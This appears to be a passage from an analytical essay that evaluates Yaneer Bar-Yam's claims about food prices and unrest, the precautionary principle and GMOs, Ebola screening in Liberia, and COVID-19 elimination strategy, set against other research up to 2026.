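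The predicted bubble did not arrive, and in *South African Riots* (2013), Bar-Yam, Lagi and Bar-Yam reported that prices had stayed roughly flat, close to the threshold, from August to November 2012. They suggested that calls to suspend the ethanol quota might have calmed the market. But the quota remained, and they were still urging the government to restore limits on speculation, so the policies they had asked for cannot explain why the bubble did not arrive. By October 2015 NECSI described food prices as "in retreat".

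To compare the threshold of 210 with recent prices, we have to convert it, because FAO changed the index in July 2020. The old index set the 2002–04 average at 100, and the new one sets the 2014–16 average at 100. The Poultry Site's *UN world food price index hits 17-month low* (2020) puts May 2020 at 162.5 on the old scale. Reuters' *World food price index rises in June, first increase in 2020* (2020) puts June at 93.2 on the new scale, up 2.4% from May, so May was 91.0. One new point therefore equals about 1.79 old points, and the threshold becomes roughly 118. The conversion is approximate because FAO also widened the range of prices the index covers.

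| Month | New scale | Old scale | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 91 | 162.5 | 23% below |
| March 2022 (peak) | 160 | 286 | 36% above |
| November 2026 | 132 | 236 | 12% above |

The trend that was supposed to keep prices above the threshold from 2012 or 2013 had ended by 2020. Unrest also broke out when world prices were low. In Sudan, protests over the price of bread began in December 2018 and led to the fall of President Omar al-Bashir four months later, although the world index was then about as low as in May 2020. The Sudanese government had cut bread subsidies, which raised the local price.

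The peak of March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, was a better test of the threshold itself. American consumer prices had risen by less than a third since 2011, so food prices were above the threshold even after adjusting for inflation. No wave of revolutions like that of 2011 followed. Protesters drove out Sri Lanka's president in July 2022 amid shortages of fuel, food and medicine, but the country had also run out of foreign currency. The causes of the peak also differed from those in NECSI's model. *How to understand high global food price?*, a machine-learning study of prices up to May 2022, attributes the rise during the pandemic mainly to the supply of dollars and the price of crude oil.

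FAO put the index at 132.0 in November 2026, which is 17.6% below the 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). That is about 12% above the unadjusted threshold, but general prices have risen by far more than 12% since 2011 in almost every country, so the index is below the threshold in real terms. Bar-Yam and colleagues pointed out that the right measure depends on whether poor people's incomes keep up with inflation, which varies from place to place. A single world figure cannot capture that variation, and 210 is best understood as a description of 2008 and 2011.

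### Local buffers and their limits

The food price threshold relates to Bar-Yam's broader argument about interdependence. Lagi and colleagues observed that poor countries once relied on subsistence farming or local supplies, which could buffer them when world prices rose. Many of these countries now import much of their food, so US fuel policy can change the price of bread in Egypt.

This is plausible, but the study did not compare countries with large and small local supplies. Its own exceptions show that relying on local food can also be dangerous. Three of the riots at low world prices, in Burundi in 2005 and in Somalia and India in 2007, followed local troubles such as floods, conflict and the plight of refugees. Growing all its own food would protect a village from high world prices but not from a flood, while grain reserves would help with both.

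Cutting a country off from the world market can also shift the problem to other countries. According to Lagi and colleagues, China's trade rules kept its domestic grain prices largely separate from world prices. India tried something similar when it stopped rice exports as wheat prices rose, and they attribute the 2008 peak in world rice prices directly to the reaction. Brander, Bernauer and Huss (2023), in *Trade policy announcements can increase price volatility in global food commodity markets*, found that such announcements could make world wheat and maize prices less stable, especially when stocks were low. They recommended larger stocks. A reserve built up in good years protects a country without taking grain off the market in a crisis.

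NECSI aimed most of its proposed remedies at the United States. Lagi and colleagues wanted to restore the traditional limits on commodity trading, including those of the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, and to convert much less corn into ethanol. They did not want to ban speculation, because in their model a modest amount of it can steady prices. For poor countries, NECSI researchers recommended food subsidies, with help from abroad for governments that could not afford them. The ethanol proposal is the strongest, because using less corn for fuel would leave more for food whether or not the speculation model is right.

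### One trigger or several stresses

The best independent support for a link between food prices and unrest comes from the economist Marc Bellemare's *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015). Unrest can itself raise prices, for example by disrupting transport, so a correlation does not show which causes which. Bellemare therefore used natural disasters, which reduce the food supply but are not caused by riots, to estimate the effect of prices on unrest. He found that rising food prices increased unrest between 1990 and 2011. The method assumes that disasters affect unrest only through food prices, which is questionable if a flood also leaves people homeless and angry with their government.

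Bellemare's result supports Bar-Yam's claim that the level of food prices matters. In *When Do Food Prices Cause Social Unrest?* (Bellemare, 2014), he adds that volatile prices do not seem to increase unrest and may even be associated with less of it. But he does not treat food as the whole explanation. He warns policymakers against removing food subsidies where people already have other grievances, such as high unemployment, and gives Tunisia and Egypt in late 2010 as examples.

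World prices rose for every importer in 2011, yet some governments fell, some survived and others faced little protest. Lagi and colleagues replied that some countries had controlled food prices after the riots of 2008, and that only a few had to fail for the protests to spread. That is reasonable, but it makes local policy and the example of neighbours part of the cause. After police killed 34 striking miners at Marikana, South Africa, in August 2012, Bar-Yam and colleagues at NECSI linked the strikes to record maize prices, but they also argued that near the threshold local conditions can decide whether violence breaks out.

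Yemen shows how hard it is to separate the effect of food prices from other causes of unrest. In *Conflict in Yemen*, Gros, Gard-Murray and Bar-Yam (2012) used the size of the areas in which different groups lived to predict where ethnic violence would occur. The correlation between predicted and actual locations was about 0.7 from 2005 to 2007 but between −0.2 and 0.2 from 2008 to 2011. They inferred that food prices had become the main cause of violence. The change suggests that something new was happening, but the study did not measure local food prices, and southerners had resented northern rule since unification in 1990.

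The argument is weaker still for Syria. NECSI asserts that food riots destabilized the country, but its price model covers only prices and its unrest study tests only timing. Syria had a severe drought in the years before 2011, although researchers disagree about how much it contributed to the uprising. The government then shot at protesters, opponents took up arms and foreign powers joined in. Cheaper bread might have delayed the first protests, but there is no evidence that it would have prevented the war. For both Yemen and Syria, Bar-Yam also proposed autonomy for ethnic groups in separate regions, which would address a cause of violence unrelated to American corn.

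Thomas Homer-Dixon, the political scientist who had used the example of two linked villages in 2008, views such events differently. In 2015 he and his colleagues described "synchronous failure", in which several stresses build up at the same time, combine to overwhelm one system and then spread the crisis to others. They used the food and energy crisis of 2008 as a case study. He later helped develop the idea of a "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become so entangled that they do more harm together than they would separately.

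Bar-Yam and his colleagues describe a row of "dominos" running from housing to shares, commodities and unrest. If they are right, removing one domino protects all those after it, and changing two American laws could have prevented the Arab Spring. On Homer-Dixon's account, cheaper food would have made an uprising less likely, but unemployment, repression and drought would have remained, and another shock could have set one off. His account fits Bellemare's findings and the differences between countries better, but it is much harder to test because it gives no figure like 210 that could turn out to be wrong.

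## Ebola, COVID-19 and the argument from ruin, 2014 to 2026

The financial and food crises did great harm, but banks reopened and food prices came down again. From 2014 Bar-Yam wrote more about ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as extinction. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), he and four co-authors proposed a rule for avoiding it. The first author was Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader known for his books on rare, extreme events.

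### A rule for risks of ruin

Precautionary principles generally hold that people should guard against serious harm before science has proved the danger. Taleb and colleagues reserved theirs for harm that could be both global and irreversible. They argued that nobody should take an action that might cause such harm without near-certainty that it is safe, and that its proponents must supply the evidence. For local harm, they accepted ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A chemical plant that could poison one valley is a local risk, because a mistake there leaves the rest of the world intact and able to learn from it.

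Small risks of ruin accumulate. Someone who takes a 1% risk once has a 99% chance of surviving it, but the chance of surviving 100 such risks is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Risk of ruin each time | Survival after 10 times | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Taleb and colleagues also measured harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. They counted the harm of extinction as infinite because it lasts forever, and argued that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They added that losses in separate regions tend to average out, but that in an interdependent world one pandemic or crash can do more damage than all the smaller events combined.

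The calculation assumes that the risk does not shrink quickly. If people learn from each scare and halve the risk every time, starting from 1%, their chance of surviving forever is about 98%. A worse problem is that the argument from infinite harm also applies to precaution. A ban on a new crop might, with some tiny probability, lead to famine, war and extinction. Allowing the crop and banning it then both carry an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses no longer helps anyone choose.

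The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected on similar grounds that precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Taleb and colleagues replied that Sunstein failed to distinguish local harm from global ruin. A pedestrian who misjudges traffic may die, but the harm does not spread to everyone else. The distinction answers the objection for everyday risks, but not for choices where acting and not acting could both cause global harm.

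They acknowledged that preventive measures can "introduce new systemic risks". They therefore preferred removing a threat, or the links that spread it, to adding something new. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but removing a link can also do harm. Closing a border stops infected travellers but can also block medicines and cost people their wages.

### The dispute over modified crops

Taleb and colleagues used two technologies to show where their rule applies. They left small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because its dangers are well studied and mostly local. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops because these can crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can recall the new genes. Almost 90% of American corn was already genetically modified in 2014, so a hidden harm could reach many people. They argued that in traditional breeding, harmful varieties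 die out locally before they spread. On their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues specify that they mean crops made by transferring genes, which they put in a different class of risk from conventional breeding.

Biology was the main point of dispute. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), a response to an earlier draft, called the argument mathematically rigorous but "too absolute" and "biologically naive". The Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia objected that the fear of global famine ignored "biological realities and constraints". Taleb and colleagues answered that nobody asks an expert on roulette odds whether he is a carpenter, and that knowing how genes work does not make someone an expert on risk.

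The roulette comparison is weak because everyone knows how a roulette wheel can land. Whether a modified plant could cause worldwide harm depends on facts about plants that can't be derived from probability theory. Their stronger argument is about monoculture, the planting of one crop over huge areas, which lets a single disease destroy a food supply. But this danger doesn't depend on genetic modification, since the potatoes that failed in Ireland in the 1840s were conventional.

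Supporters of modified crops also said that banning them could lead to deaths. They pointed to golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A and could help malnourished children. Taleb and colleagues compared this to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They recommended instead adding vitamin supplements to ordinary food and, in line with NECSI's work on food prices, turning less corn into ethanol. Those alternatives are reasonable, but the comparison assumes the danger that their critics dispute.

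### How Liberia stopped Ebola

The paper appeared in October 2014, during the largest Ebola epidemic on record. That January, Bar-Yam had told the World Health Organization (WHO) that growing transport in Africa increased the risk from Ebola. Two months later, health officials identified the outbreak in West Africa.

The usual response is contact tracing, in which health workers ask patients whom they have met and then monitor those people for symptoms. Bar-Yam (2016), in *How community response stopped Ebola*, explains that tracing fell behind because early Ebola resembles other infections, passengers in shared taxis don't know each other's names, and every new patient creates more work for the tracers. He proposed that neighbourhood teams check everyone in an affected community for fever each day and isolate anyone who had one, while travel limits protected other communities. The number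 of workers needed would then depend on the number of affected areas rather than the number of patients.

In early October Bar-Yam learned by telephone that Liberian teams had been going door to door with infrared thermometers since mid-September. Cases fell steeply from about that time, and they fell in Sierra Leone after teams adopted the same approach in December. He wrote that he knew of no other "similarly validated explanation" for the end of the outbreak.

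For validation, *Beyond Contact Tracing* (Wong, Cooney and Bar-Yam, 2016) used a simulation of 10,000 people on a grid. Each infected person was contagious for six days and could infect four neighbours and, less often, someone chosen at random. Once screening began, people who complied went into isolation after their first contagious day.

By one estimate, each case infected about 1.7 others before screening began. If screening prevents half of those infections, each case infects 0.85 others and the outbreak shrinks. In the simulations, 40% compliance ended the outbreak and 50% matched the fall in Liberian cases. A more contagious version of the virus required more than 40% compliance, and 60% was enough to end the outbreak. Travel limits helped most when compliance was low. Without them, compliance of 20% to 40% made the outbreak last longer, because it slowed the virus without stopping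 it.

The match with Liberian data does not show that screening caused the decline, because anything that halved transmission would produce a similar curve. Wong and colleagues chose the 50% figure to fit the case counts and acknowledged that the direct cause of the decline was "not well documented".

Screening also started too late to be the whole explanation. Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues found in *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia* (2017) that the number of people each case infected began to fall in mid-August, a month before the door-to-door checks started, and dropped below one around 24 September. In Lofa County, cases peaked in late August. Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues, in *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* (2017), attributed the decline there both to an increase in treatment beds from 10 to about 100 and to a rough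 doubling in the share of patients who sought care.

Kirsch and colleagues thought that changes in behaviour probably mattered most. In a July survey, 84% of Liberians did not believe that Ebola existed in their country. By the end of September, 98% of people in another survey believed it was real. Burial teams were also replacing traditional funerals, at which mourners could catch the virus from the body. Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, who included Liberian health officials, also concluded in *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (2016) that no single factor explained the result. They noted that the isolation of many patients and the prompt removal of bodies came before the documented fall in cases in the county that includes Monrovia, the capital.

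Local travel limits had mixed results. In August 2014 soldiers enforced a quarantine of West Point, a poor neighbourhood of Monrovia. *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* reports that many people were injured and one died in the clashes. In the village of Mawah, officials first explained Ebola to local leaders and sought their cooperation, according to *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission* (Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues, 2015). The approach in Mawah is closer to what Bar-Yam had in mind, since Wong and colleagues considered heavy use of force unworkable and undesirable.

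Bar-Yam was probably right that Liberian communities did more to reverse the epidemic than the large foreign operation, which opened most of its treatment beds after the peak. His narrower claim, that fever screening was the decisive measure, remains unproven. Researchers could have tested it by comparing neighbourhoods that began screening on different dates.

### The warning of January 2020

On 26 January 2020, when China had confirmed only about 2,000 cases of the new coronavirus, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) called for drastic early limits on travel in their paper *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*. They argued that the first data would understate the danger, because early averages miss rare events in which one person infects many others and deaths come weeks after infections. In their view, cutting travel was the only response that would work even if the estimates were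 wrong. They wrote that cutting travel would "cost something", but that failing to cut it would "eventually cost everything", if not in this pandemic then in a later one.

They were right about the spread while WHO was still advising against travel restrictions. On deaths, they considered that delays make an early death rate look too low, but not that missing mild cases makes it look too high. In March 2020 WHO reported that 3.4% of known patients had died, while later estimates for most countries put the risk of death per infection below 1%. COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening extinction, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis was enough to justify acting early.

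### Eliminating the virus region by region

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2020), in *The impact of travel and timing in eliminating COVID-19*, formalized the case for travel limits in a model based on the average number of other regions each infected region infects. If this average is below one, the number of infected regions falls to zero. The average is proportional to the amount of travel and grows exponentially with the delay before a region acts.

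Suppose cases double every four days and each infected region normally infects four others before it acts. Acting eight days sooner reduces that number to one, and so does cutting travel by three quarters. Doing both reduces it to a quarter, so the number of infected regions soon falls to zero. A region with no cases can then lift its internal restrictions, provided it reacts quickly to any new case. In March 2020 Bar-Yam called for a five-week lockdown of the entire United States, but the federal government did not order one.

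New Zealand and Australia did pursue elimination, closing their borders in March 2020 and using lockdowns to bring local transmission to zero or close to it. By the end of 2021, COVID-19 had killed about 10 people per million in New Zealand and 90 in Australia, compared with about 2,500 in the United States. Bar-Yam told Philippe (2022), in *COVID-19*, that the two countries had done better on "mortality, economics, mobility and even liberties" and had needed only short, local lockdowns after the first.

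Bar-Yam was clearly right about deaths, but his account of liberties leaves out a lot. Most New Zealanders lived fairly normally for much of 2020 and 2021, but citizens abroad had to enter a lottery for places in quarantine. In 2022 the High Court ruled that this system had infringed some citizens' right to return. In Australia, Melbourne spent 262 days under lockdown. Both countries also had advantages that most others lacked, including no land borders and few cases when they acted.

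The more contagious Delta variant ended elimination in most of Australia and New Zealand before Omicron arrived. New South Wales and Victoria stopped trying to reach zero cases in August and September 2021, and New Zealand announced a change of policy in October. By the time Omicron spread widely in early 2022, most adults in both countries had received two doses of vaccine. Elimination had therefore saved many lives by delaying infection, but it had not produced the lasting exit from the pandemic that Bar-Yam wanted. He blamed other Western countries for letting the virus circulate, which exposed Australia and New Zealand to imported cases and new variants.

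Bar-Yam told Philippe that elimination had become easier despite Omicron, partly because cheap mass testing had improved. He also argued that Omicron passes from person to person faster, so cases fall faster once each one infects fewer than one other. If each case infects 0.8 others, cases drop by 99% in about 62 days when each round of infection takes three days, and in about 103 days when it takes five. His point about speed is correct, but the hard part is getting infections per case below one with such a contagious virus. Shanghai did so in spring 2022 by confining most of its 25 million residents for about two months. China abandoned its zero-COVID policy that December, when many older people still lacked booster doses, and a huge wave of deaths followed.

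Official reviews in 2024 found that the measures had saved lives. New Zealand's royal commission concluded that elimination had worked, but that some vaccine mandates had been too broad and lasted too long. Australia's inquiry warned that the public was unlikely to accept many of the measures again. That is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on people cooperating in every outbreak.

False alarms could also wear down cooperation. On 26 November 2021, the day WHO named Omicron, Bar-Yam suggested that it might be eight times as deadly as the original virus. He got this figure by extending the trend from earlier variants in a straight line. A large study in England later found that people infected with Omicron were about 69% less likely to die than people infected with Delta. Given that result, Bar-Yam's figure could be right only if Delta had been about 26 times as deadly as the original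 virus, and Delta was far less deadly than that.

### Distributed response

Bar-Yam's alternative to central control is distributed response, in which many coordinated local groups act without waiting for one authority. In the interview with Philippe, he compared it to the brain, which has no "master neuron". An effective network, he said, gives each person a role that matches what they know and do well. This extends his older argument that one person at the top of a hierarchy cannot handle enough information. He thinks elections do not solve this problem because they still give power to a few people.

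During the pandemic, Bar-Yam co-founded the World Health Network to put the idea into practice. Its doctors, scientists and other volunteers publish health alerts and advice, but they cannot close borders or pay people to stay at home.

The countries that eliminated COVID-19 relied on national and state governments. This fits Bar-Yam's theory better than it fits his remedy. Hierarchies are good at getting millions of people to do a simple task at once, such as staying at home. Local groups have a clearer advantage in work that varies from street to street, such as persuading a frightened family in Monrovia to let a burial team in.

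### How likely is extinction?

Bar-Yam told Philippe that if people do not stop outbreaks like COVID-19, "we will certainly go extinct and it won't take very long". He also warned that infection might cause massive numbers of deaths from heart attacks and strokes over several years. Studies have found higher risks of both after infection, but life expectancy had returned to about its pre-pandemic level in most countries by 2024.

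Other estimates of extinction risk are far lower. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that a natural pandemic would permanently destroy humanity's prospects at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. At that rate, the chance of survival would take almost 700,000 years to fall to one half. Ord put the risk from engineered pathogens much higher, at 1 in 30, but Bar-Yam's argument concerns natural evolution and travel. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that engineered pathogens would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1% among specialists and 0.01% among people with strong forecasting records.

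Severe pandemics are much more likely than extinction. Marani and colleagues (2021) studied four centuries of epidemics and estimated that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year, or about 64% over 50 years.

None of these figures is a measurement, and Bar-Yam could fairly reply that most of history took place before mass air travel. But his prediction depends on the 2006 host-pathogen model, which, as he had acknowledged in 2016, leaves out how people respond. His word "certainly" therefore rests only on the assumption that people never respond well enough, and they usually do respond when a disease is very deadly.

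### Positions in 2026

Bar-Yam and the World Health Network have not softened their views. In January 2026 the network asked WHO to support universal respirator use in health care. Respirators filter air more effectively than surgical masks. The network describes the COVID-19 pandemic as in its seventh year, although WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023. It also called for better international coordination after an outbreak of Andes hantavirus in May 2026 and expressed "grave concern" about the dismantling of American public health institutions.

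An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda revived Bar-Yam's 2014 argument. WHO's director-general declared the outbreak an international emergency on 17 May 2026, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2026). The World Health Network said that the Congolese outbreak was out of control and that contact tracing had failed, and it called for a community-led response.

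Liberia's experience supports the call for community leadership, but it doesn't show that contact tracing is useless. Tracing there fell behind when there were many cases and worked better once there were few. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas, Liberia* reports that transmission fell by 94% in nine rural outbreaks after community interventions began. In the rural strategy that Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues describe, teams worked with local leaders and traced contacts at the same time.
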